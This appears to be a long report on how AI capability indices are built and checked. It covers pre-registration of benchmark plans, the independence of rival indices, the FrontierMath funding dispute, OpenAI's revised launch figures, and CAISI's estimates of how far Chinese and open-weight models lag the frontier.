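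The template also allows a plan to branch. For example, researchers can register in advance that they will switch to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

Government guidance has moved in the same direction but not as far. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, announced a draft of voluntary guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's practices in order: evaluators define their objectives before selecting benchmarks, then design and document the test procedure, and finally report claims with suitable qualifications.

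In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, and to record each change to a prompt or setting, with the reason and the effect. It also suggests that evaluators adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the questions and keep the other 20–30% for the final result, without looking at those beforehand.

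The Network's glossary calls pre-registration best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before starting work on the model. The definition does not mention a public record, so an evaluator could follow it entirely in-house.

### Registered plans in use

PREP-Eval and Vaccaro's template are proposals, but evaluators already use pre-registration. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute says it pre-registers evaluations to work faster without lowering quality. Several papers from 2026 also show what a registered AI test looks like.

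*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests three leading models. Before generating any data, the researchers put their predictions, pass marks, prompts and grading scripts in a file under version control, which records every edit. If they later found a flaw in a prediction or criterion, they left the original file unchanged. This guards against the temptation to reword criteria afterwards, which is especially strong with language models because their criteria are often written in ordinary prose that is easy to change.

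*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) froze its plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026 and published a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The paper timestamped each later change in a log. It also disclosed that three of the training runs in one experiment predated the freeze and that ten more were added afterwards.

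*IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, departed from its pre-registered plan. The researchers registered the plan before the main round of data collection and later published a table of deviations. They added a general system prompt, although the plan said there would be none. They planned a detailed second evaluation of every response but did this for only 245 of the 3,600 responses in the main run. They also did not carry out a planned check of that evaluation against doctors' judgements.

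One of the changes affected a main result. The registered plan was to average the scores for each medical scenario and leave out empty answers. The researchers instead analysed individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a score of 4. Under the registered method, five of the six models show the predicted problem, and the result for GPT-5.2 is not statistically significant. Readers who distrust the new method can use the registered result instead, which they could not do without the plan and the table.

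### Registering for the next model

A drug trial's plan is credible partly because the data do not exist when the researchers register it. If an AI model is already available, a researcher can run the whole experiment in an afternoon, find a version that gives the desired answer, then register that version as if the work had not begun.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way around this problem in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers develop their method on current models, then register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the registered analysis on the first eligible model to come out. Because that model does not exist when they register, they cannot tune their prompts to it beforehand.

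The paper is about studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify documents. Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models classified 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by AI or not. Public chatbots did not exist then, so the right answer was 0% AI-written. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories in each pair. The later day should have been lower about half the time.

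The researchers tried 11 configurations on each task. Some changed only technical settings, such as the temperature or the number of items per prompt. Others nudged the model, for instance by describing a diet programme as promising. A configuration produced a false effect if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the diaries. For each false effect, they checked whether the same configuration also produced one on the next model released.

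They did this for 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Fourteen came out before the researchers registered their own plan on 25 March 2026, and six came out afterwards, starting with Grok 4.20 on 31 March.

| | False effects | Did not carry over to the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (74%) | 54–88% |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (73%) | 58–84% |
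| Registered run on Grok 4.20, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) | – |

The protection was somewhat weaker against a researcher who chose configurations strategically. If the researcher always registered the configuration with the strongest false effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often on all models so far, testing on the next model still blocked at least 60% of attempts. If only one company's models were eligible, it blocked at least half, though those samples were small. The method did not seem to hide real effects: when Thomas and colleagues built genuine differences into the food diaries, testing on the next model detected them about as often as a second run on the same model did.

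In the paper's full results for the food-diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) produced a false effect. In 12 of those 44 cases (27%), the same configuration also produced one on the next model. A configuration that had produced a false effect once was therefore hardly more likely than any other to do so again. Most of the false effects were probably luck, since random guessing has nearly a one-in-three chance of picking the later day at least 53 times out of 100.

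In the peer-review task, the rate was 12% overall and 26% for configurations that had just worked. Four of the six repeats came from prompts that gave the model ten reviews at once, which suggests those prompts had a real bias. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method removes lucky results, as any fresh sample would, but weaker evidence that it stops a prompt that pushes many models in the same direction.

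Thomas and colleagues also consider the simpler alternative of waiting for a newer model without registering anything. The researcher could then search the configurations again, and four of the six later models produced a false effect under at least one of them. The drawback of their method is the wait for a new release. For a plan registered on a random day in the period they studied, the median wait was about ten days.

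An index-builder can also use the timing rule, even though an index measures the new model rather than using it as an instrument. The builder can fix the tests and weights before the next launch, then apply them to the new model. Unless the developer has given the builder early access, the builder cannot choose weights to suit that model's scores.

### What to register for a composite index

The templates were designed for single experiments, and an index needs some extra entries. The table shows a possible registration for an index that asks which developer has the best model for office and software work:

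| Entry | What to fix in advance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The quality to be measured and what it leaves out | Doing office and software tasks without help; excludes speech, images and cost |
| Components | The tests, their versions, the scaffold, the settings and the grader | Four named tests, run at the highest effort setting that customers can buy |
| Exclusions | Which models and runs do not count | Models that the public cannot use; runs that crash twice |
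| Weights | The percentages, and the range over which the result should hold | 25% each, checked from 15% to 35% |
| Missing scores | What happens if a model lacks a result | No index value until all four scores exist |
| Comparison | Which models, and when | Each developer's best model on 1 March |
| Margin | The smallest lead that counts | 2.5 points; anything less is a tie |
| Revision | When the index can change, and how | Every six months, with both versions published for the next three |

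The rule for missing scores can decide which model ranks first, so a builder who chooses the rule after seeing the scores can choose the winner. Suppose model A scores 60, 50 and 40 on three of four tests and has no score on the fourth, while model B scores 60, 50, 40 and 44. If the builder averages only the available scores, A leads by 50 to 48.5. If a missing score counts as zero, A falls to 37.5 and B leads.

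The margin should reflect how much the index would vary if the builder ran the tests again. If each model's index value has a standard error of 0.8 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.1 points. A lead then has to exceed about 2.2 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. It also has to hold across the registered range of weights. A model could lead by three points under equal weights and still lose at the edge of the range, and the plan should state that this would count as no clear leader.

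An index like the ECI has no percentage weights to register, so the builder would instead fix the list of benchmarks, the shape of the curve, the treatment of noise and the two anchor models. Because new data can shift old scores, the plan would also have to name the date on which the builder will copy the database.

A revision rule can include triggers as well as dates. A builder could promise to replace a test once three developers' models have scored above 95% on it, and to choose the replacement from a list published at the start. Artificial Analysis might have avoided much of the criticism of its September changes with a rule like this, because users could have seen that the launch of GPT-6 Astra had not prompted the changes.

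### The changes to GPT-6 Astra's figures

OpenAI's announcement of that model is a good example of what a register can expose. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared copies of the announcement that the Internet Archive had saved on 3 September 2026 with the version online the next evening. OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m., withdrawn it and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. Some of them then changed again:

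| Figure | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

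Astra's mathematics score stayed the same, but its lead over Fable 5.1 rose from 9.8 points to 19.6 within about three hours, then fell to 14.6. Its rate of hallucinations (made-up information) went from about a third of its predecessor's to, briefly, about a fifth.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. It said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of how the available models perform. It also said it had withdrawn the post for reasons that it could not disclose but that were unrelated to the figures. It was considering changing Sol's ExploitBench score back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

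The evidence does not show that OpenAI tried to mislead anyone. Two Anthropic models gained between 1.5 and 1.9 points on a health benchmark in the later versions, and OpenAI soon reversed several of the changes that had favoured Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that last-minute changes are common because the model and the test setup are often still shifting. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious, pointing out that a company can quickly rerun tests to get better numbers for its marketing and that OpenAI had not even published the number of questions in its hallucination test.

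A register would have made the changes easier to judge, though it would not settle that argument. If OpenAI had registered that it would test every model at the highest level available to customers, the 11.5% for Sol would have been a clear error that anyone could have pointed out. If it had registered the number of runs and how it would combine them, it would have had to state a reason for a new score. Readers learned of the changes because the Internet Archive happened to save several copies and a reporter compared them. Chen would like companies to report what has changed in a test whenever they revise a result.

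Outsiders would have little to check a changed figure against for most benchmark results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them. Only one organisation had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold just over half the time. Evaluation Cards organise what evaluators have already published, and Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a test to registries.

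### What a register cannot do

The builder of an index often knows a good deal about how models score before registering it. Scores for current models are public, so someone who wants a particular company to lead can register an index made of the tests on which its models do best. Vaccaro proposes that builders disclose all earlier work. They can lie about it, but a false statement in a dated record is riskier than silence. Registering an index to be used on the next model is a stronger safeguard, but still a partial one, because a company that is good at coding this year will probably be good at coding next year. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it could not have based its choice on that model's results, but it already knew how earlier DeepSeek models had done.

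Plans also go out of date quickly. A provider can retire a model, or a new one can refuse half the questions in a test. It helps to register a type of model instead of a particular one, as long as an outsider could apply the rule to any new release. Thomas and colleagues registered general-purpose models from four companies, left out small and specialised versions, and said they would discard any model that gave invalid answers more than half the time. For unforeseen events, the usual remedy is to depart from the plan, declare the change, and report the registered result alongside the new one where possible. A plan with many deviations loses much of its value, though readers can still see how many there were.

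If a plan is published early, a developer who knows which tests will count can train a model on similar questions, a problem that drug trials do not have. The metric's builder can avoid this by publishing only a hash of the plan at first and releasing the plan itself with the results. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the plan has not changed. The builder can also leave the plan with a trusted third party.

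But sealing makes it easier for a builder to register 20 different plans and open only the one that gave the answer they wanted, which brings back the 64%. Registries have some defences against this. AsPredicted, a popular registration service, flags and blocks near-identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework, which runs one of the largest registries, makes every plan public after a set period. A registry for AI indices would need to show how many plans each builder had sealed and open all of them on a fixed date. Once a plan is open, developers can train for its tests, so the next round needs new questions.

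Published code lets others reproduce the final version of an AI test, but it leaves out the versions that the builder tried and dropped. Some researchers think publishing the code is enough, since anyone can rerun the test cheaply. Others object that any single registered plan is arbitrary when thousands would be defensible. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests registering a set of models, prompts and settings, with a rule for combining the results. An index-builder could do the same with a range of weights.

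Pre-registration does not ensure that an index measures the right thing. A builder could register an index of graduate-level exam questions, follow the plan perfectly and call the result a measure of usefulness at work. Registering what the index is meant to measure makes the mismatch easier to see and lets reviewers object before anyone has a result to defend, but the builder can ignore them. Choosing the tests in advance also gives a critic who rejects them no more reason to accept the ranking, unless the critic and the builder agreed on the plan and its predictions.

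## What makes two indices independent

Someone who distrusts one index can check it against another. If both put the same model first, the result seems much safer, but how much safer depends on what the two indices share. Two firms with no business ties can still use the same tests, and a company can pay for an index without choosing anything in it. Four kinds of independence matter:

| Independence of | What it requires | A common way to lose it |
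|---|---|---|
| Money | The builders' income does not depend on the companies they rank | A developer pays for a benchmark |
| People | Different people, with no stake in the result, choose the tests, weights and method | One team adapts another team's code |
| Tests and data | The indices use different questions and separately collected scores | Both include the same popular benchmark |
| Statistical error | When one index overrates a model, the other is no more likely to overrate it | Developers train for the kinds of question that both indices use |

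The more independent the errors of two indices are, the stronger the evidence their agreement provides. Other kinds of independence matter largely because they make independent errors more likely, although a critic may also refuse to trust an index because of who funded it, however good its tests are.

### Who pays and who decides

Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, and researchers from its AGI Safety & Alignment team helped write it. Epoch AI states that the index itself is its own product, to which it has full rights. The code is public, so readers can test it for bias towards Google. No bias is obvious, since OpenAI and Anthropic held the record scores in the autumn of 2026, but a small one would be harder to spot.

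Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for the AECI, its own version of the index, and most of the models in it came from Epoch's public data, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic has a stake in the result and made the choices itself, but its tests are largely separate from Epoch's. If both indices showed progress speeding up, a quirk of the public benchmarks would be an unlikely explanation, but a flaw in the S-shaped curve that both use would still be possible.

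The Intelligence Index does not use Epoch's data or method. However, one of the investors in Artificial Analysis sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The firm says that investors have no say in its methods. An Anthropic model led the index in November 2026, which is consistent with that claim, but nobody can confirm the claim from the scores. The investor's tie to OpenAI makes it more important for the firm to explain changes such as the September revision, which helped an OpenAI model in the week the model launched.

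### The dispute over FrontierMath

The best-known argument about independence in AI testing concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark Epoch AI announced in November 2024. A few weeks later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on it, and at about the same time Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this support. A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then drew wider attention to it.

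Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but could not share the questions with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

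Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It asked before the November launch but received an answer only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch conceded that it should have told them more systematically.

Epoch's reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* acknowledged that OpenAI's agreement not to train models on the problems was only verbal. Even if OpenAI kept its word, access to a test can help a company in other ways. Its staff can see which branches of mathematics to focus on, or try several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that does best.

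Epoch responded with the holdout set and a promise to tell contributors and the public about funding and data access from the start. Romer, an economist, objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was not a real holdout, because OpenAI would still own and see the 50 problem statements and lack only the solutions. Romer wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Withholding the solutions prevents a company from copying the answers, but the company could still pay mathematicians to work them out.

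In April 2026, the data notes for Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still stated that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it. Although the notes disclose this advantage, OpenAI's competitors still do not have the same access.

The dispute also bears on the ECI, because four of the 59 components now listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* are the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath's main set and of its hardest tier. So OpenAI paid for some of the tests in the index, and Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind it. Two rival sponsors are probably better than one, since neither would want the index to favour the other.

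### Why agreement can be weak evidence

If several indices of the same capability have independent errors, averaging the indices partly cancels the errors out. Averaging helps much less when the errors tend to be in the same direction.

Let there be k indices whose errors all have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The error of their average then has variance:

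σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The average of n fully independent indices would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent measures:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The results for a few values are:

| Correlation between errors | 2 indices | 4 indices | 10 indices | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
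| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Four indices with errors correlated at 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Averaging them makes the margin of error only 8% smaller than that of a single index, whereas averaging four independent indices would halve it. Adding more indices of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors. Here that limit is 1.25.

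Nobody can observe ρ directly. The correlation between two indices' scores is easy to calculate, but it is a different quantity. *Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers, reports a correlation of 0.934 between the ECI and Chatbot Arena ratings across 53 models. Two perfect indices would have a correlation of 1 and no errors, so a high correlation can come from shared accuracy or from shared mistakes.

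Two indices can correlate strongly whether their errors are independent or correlated. Suppose each index has a typical error of 3 points. If the models' true capabilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores on the two indices will have a correlation of 0.92 when the errors are independent and 0.98 when the errors are correlated at 0.8. For a group of leading models whose true capabilities have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.31 with independent errors but is still 0.86 with correlated errors. If two indices agree closely on the order of models that are nearly equal, their errors may well be correlated.

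The most obvious way for two indices to share errors is to use the same tests. GPQA Diamond is on the ECI's list and was in the Intelligence Index until September 2026, so a developer that trained on similar questions would have raised its scores on both. Indices built by different groups can also share data. Ho and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs only existing results, but any other index that uses those results has the same errors. The Progress Index from Artificial Analysis also draws on Epoch's design, so its agreement with the ECI would be weak evidence that the design is sound.

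Tests with different names can measure much the same thing. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools correctly, has 20 categories of task. Sha and Zhao found that a single dimension accounted for 81% of the differences between models on it. They also found that models ranked almost identically across the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, which range from biology to economics.

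Agreement between two indices can be stronger evidence when their makers have opposed interests. If OpenAI and Anthropic each built an index, each might favour its own models, so their errors would tend to go in opposite directions. At a correlation of −0.5, the formula gives two such indices an effective number of four. A result that both indices supported would be stronger evidence than the same result from two neutral firms that used the same public tests.

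### One audit on three scales

*Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, is a good model of how to check a finding across indices. The two researchers wanted to know how far the AI models in academic papers were behind the best ones available when the tests took place. They registered their plan on the Open Science Framework, and their search found 18,574 papers that had tested a named language model on a practical task in medicine, law, coding or another field. They used the ECI as their main scale and repeated three results on Arena ratings and on the Artificial Analysis index:

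| Hypothesis | ECI | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers test models behind the frontier | Held: median gap of 10.45 points | Held: 94.43 rating points | Held |
| The gap is widening | Held: by 4.07 points a year | Held: by 28.8 rating points a year | Held |
| Papers test a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family is available | Could not fail: median gap of 12.63 points | Held: 111.89 rating points | Did not hold: median gap of zero |

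The researchers counted a paper only if the same model family included a model with a higher ECI score, so every ECI gap was bound to be positive and the hypothesis about model families could not fail on that index. Only the other two scales could test the hypothesis, and they disagreed. Gringras and Salahshoor could not tell whether the zero result on one of them came from tied scores, from matching two models to one entry in the index, or from something else. Someone who saw only the ECI result might have thought this finding was as solid as the other two findings.

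It was also sensitive to release dates. Two models counted as a pair only if they came out within 90 days of each other. Well over half the papers in this part of the audit paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose listed dates were exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the limit. Correcting the date reduced the median gap on the ECI from 12.63 points to 8.54.

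The researchers preregistered that they would not require a result to hold on every scale, but they reported all the results. They also reported the failure of another preregistered hypothesis, that papers with negative conclusions about AI tested weaker models. However, they did not report a planned check that would have recalculated the ECI under three other sets of weights.

Using three scales tested only the choice of scale, because every version of the analysis used the same papers, the same AI model to extract the details and the same guesses about dates. Most papers do not state when the tests took place, so the researchers assumed it was 180 days before publication. If they assumed no delay, the median gap rose to 14.84 ECI points, and if they assumed a year, it fell to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, it was 3.52. The direction of the finding was the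 same in every check, but its size depended heavily on the assumed delay, which had nothing to do with the index.

### Twenty-nine teams and one set of data

Testing a finding on several scales can show whether it depends on the index, but not how much it depends on the analyst. Researchers in other fields have measured the analyst's influence by giving the same data to many teams.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All 61 analysts received the same data on 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, covering about 146,000 player-referee pairs. Each team chose its own method, received comments from other teams and could then revise its work.

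The teams expressed their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. The analysts' expertise, their earlier beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not explain much of the spread.

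With only one team, the public would have seen one of these answers without learning that other teams could reach different ones. Two teams picked at random would have had a 44% chance of disagreeing about whether there was a significant effect. Similarly, when a single independent organisation builds an index, its independence removes one reason to expect bias but doesn't show what another equally honest builder would have found.

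Part of the spread arose because teams interpreted the question differently. Some compared the raw rates of red cards, while others tried to isolate discrimination by adjusting for position, height and similar factors. Sociologists later limited the question to discrimination and ran 486 reasonable versions of the analysis. The median odds ratio was nearly the same, at 1.28, but the standard deviation fell from 0.45 to 0.06.

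An index of "general capability" has the same problem, and a precise definition might reduce disagreement more than adding several teams would. But the sociologists also warned that all 486 versions could be wrong, because the data lacked facts such as exactly how many minutes each player spent on the pitch.

The football study might have been an unusually bad case. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a much broader exercise, in which 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses of claims from 100 published studies. About 74% of the reanalyses supported the original conclusion, 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original effect size. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion.

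On that evidence, a second team will usually confirm the direction of a result but often not its size. This is reassuring for a claim that one model is much better than another, but less so for an estimate of how many months one country is behind another.

AI agents could make such exercises much cheaper, but agents that run on the same model are far from independent. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a pilot in which 150 agents, running on two of Anthropic's Claude models, analysed the same data from the New York Stock Exchange. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. All 50 agents running on Claude Opus chose the same type of statistic to measure market efficiency, so on that decision they provided no more independent evidence than a single agent would have. Of the 100 agents running on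 Claude Sonnet, 87% chose a different type.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that changing the AI agents' model or persona shifted the results, even among analyses that an AI auditor had approved. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore choose agents likely to give it. A builder who used agents to design alternative indices could reduce this risk by using models from several companies and fixing the instructions beforehand.

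### Access and secrecy

People with no stake in a result usually have less access to the models. Anthropic could run hundreds of internal benchmarks on Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch AI* records that Epoch and METR also tested the model before its release. Outsiders can do this only if the developer agrees, and an evaluator who depends on such invitations may hesitate to publish harsh results. An evaluator who refuses them must wait for the release and pay for every test.

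Funding creates a similar problem. Epoch approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which also provided technical expertise. Without an industry sponsor, the benchmark might have been smaller or not existed at all. A foundation or government grant would avoid the conflict of interest, but the people who know best how to test frontier models often work for the companies that build them.

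Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on its questions, but it also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch had published only 12 of FrontierMath's 350 problems when it released an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the full set. By then, people had cited FrontierMath scores for a year and a half without being able to look for those errors.

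The questions in Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, were public, so outside researchers could check them. They found that eight leading models scored, on average, 7 to 10 percentage points higher on a corrected version than on the original. Developers could also read the questions, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model can handle new ones.

A builder can get some of both benefits by letting an outside expert inspect a private test under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing the questions after retiring them. Two organisations can also keep separate private tests of the same skill, so that a leak or a batch of wrong answers affects only one test. These measures require the builder to control the questions. Under the terms Epoch described, it would need OpenAI's written permission to show an outside auditor the problems OpenAI had commissioned.

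## How far Chinese and open-weight models lag

In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluation had two of the safeguards that critics of AI indices ask for. CAISI sells no AI models, and it stated that it had fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. By December, published estimates of the gap between the best American models and the best Chinese or open-weight ones still ranged from a few months to a year.

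### Nine tests and one score

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and published its scores beside those of three American models:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
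| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| **CAISI's fitted score** | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Two of the nine tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are held out, meaning developers cannot see the questions. CAISI wrote PortBench itself, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, although a few outside parties may have seen its puzzles. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking challenges. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of them and estimated the 32% from those.

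CAISI used the one-parameter version of item response theory to turn the results into one score per model. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek by 199 points, so its odds are about 3.1 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus should succeed about 76% of the time.

The threefold odds apply to single tasks, and the effect on a whole test is usually smaller. Suppose DeepSeek solves half the tasks in a test 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, for a score of 50%. With 3.1 times the odds, Opus would solve the easy half 98% of the time and the hard half 14% of the time, for a score of 56%. A gap of a few percentage points can therefore be large on CAISI's scale.

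CAISI measured the gap in months by finding when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's score had a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. American models took about six months to gain the 200 points between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so 28 points is less than a month of progress. That is too little to explain by itself why CAISI's results implied a lag of eight months and DeepSeek's own results a lag of two.

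### Reweighting the published scores

CAISI weighted its five domains equally. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test in their domain, so each counted for 20% of the total, while PortBench counted for 10%. DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on these three tests, which together made up half the total weight. DeepSeek beat Opus on all three mathematics tests, but each of those counted for less than 7%.

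Simple averages of the published percentages show how much this matters. They are not CAISI's method, which estimates capability from individual tasks and drew on 16 benchmarks for its chart of progress over time. The table gives the lead in percentage points:

| Tests included | Domains weighted equally | Benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | Opus by 7.7 | Opus by 4.8 |
| Without the two held-out tests | Opus by 4.0 | Opus by 1.4 |
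| Without the cyber test as well | Opus by 0.6 | DeepSeek by 0.7 |

The last row is effectively a tie, since rounding alone could move each score by half a point. DeepSeek appears to have caught up with Opus 4.6 on public tests of science, mathematics and software repair, much as DeepSeek's own report suggested, but it appears well behind on hacking, unfamiliar puzzles and unpublished programming tasks.

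However, no choice of weights can put DeepSeek ahead of GPT-5.5, which scored higher on eight of the tests and tied on the ninth. Even in the last row, GPT-5.5 leads by 4.0 or 4.8 points. If the scores are accurate, DeepSeek was behind the frontier in April 2026. The choice of tests and weights affects how far behind it was, and whether it had reached the level of a model that was then two months old.

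### Why months, points and percentages do not convert

A lag in months is the time between a new model's release and that of an earlier frontier model that performed about as well. A gap in points is the difference between the new model's score and that of the best model available now, and the two measures can give very different impressions.

Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January, 110 in June and 130 in July, and nothing better comes out that year. An open-weight model that scores 110 in July is 20 points behind but a month late. Another that scores 129 in December is one point behind, but the latest closed model it matches or beats came out in June, so it is six months late.

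Converting between a lag in time and a gap in capability requires knowing how fast the frontier was moving. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports April 2026 estimates from the firm Lyptus Research that the length of hacking task a leading model can complete was doubling every 5.7 months, and that open models were 5.7 months behind. The lag equals one doubling time, which implies that open models could complete tasks about half as long, but this conversion fails if progress comes in jumps.

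Percentage gaps have a different problem, which is that they mean little on a scale without a true zero, such as Chatbot Arena's ratings. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. If one model is rated 1,500 and another 1,455, the second is 3% behind, and the first should win about 56% of their contests. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but reduce the gap to 1.8%. DeepSeek's 20% gap behind Opus 4.6 on CAISI's scale is just as arbitrary.

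Ranks are also a poor measure of the lag. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's list in July and ninth by September. American companies had released several new models in between, and such releases can push a model down six places whether they are slightly or far better.

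Even two estimates in months may not be comparable, because evaluators can count back from the trailing model's release date or from their own publication date. Counting from the publication date adds a month to the lag for every month that passes without a better open-weight model.

### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall capability on par with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those dates imply lags of about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity.

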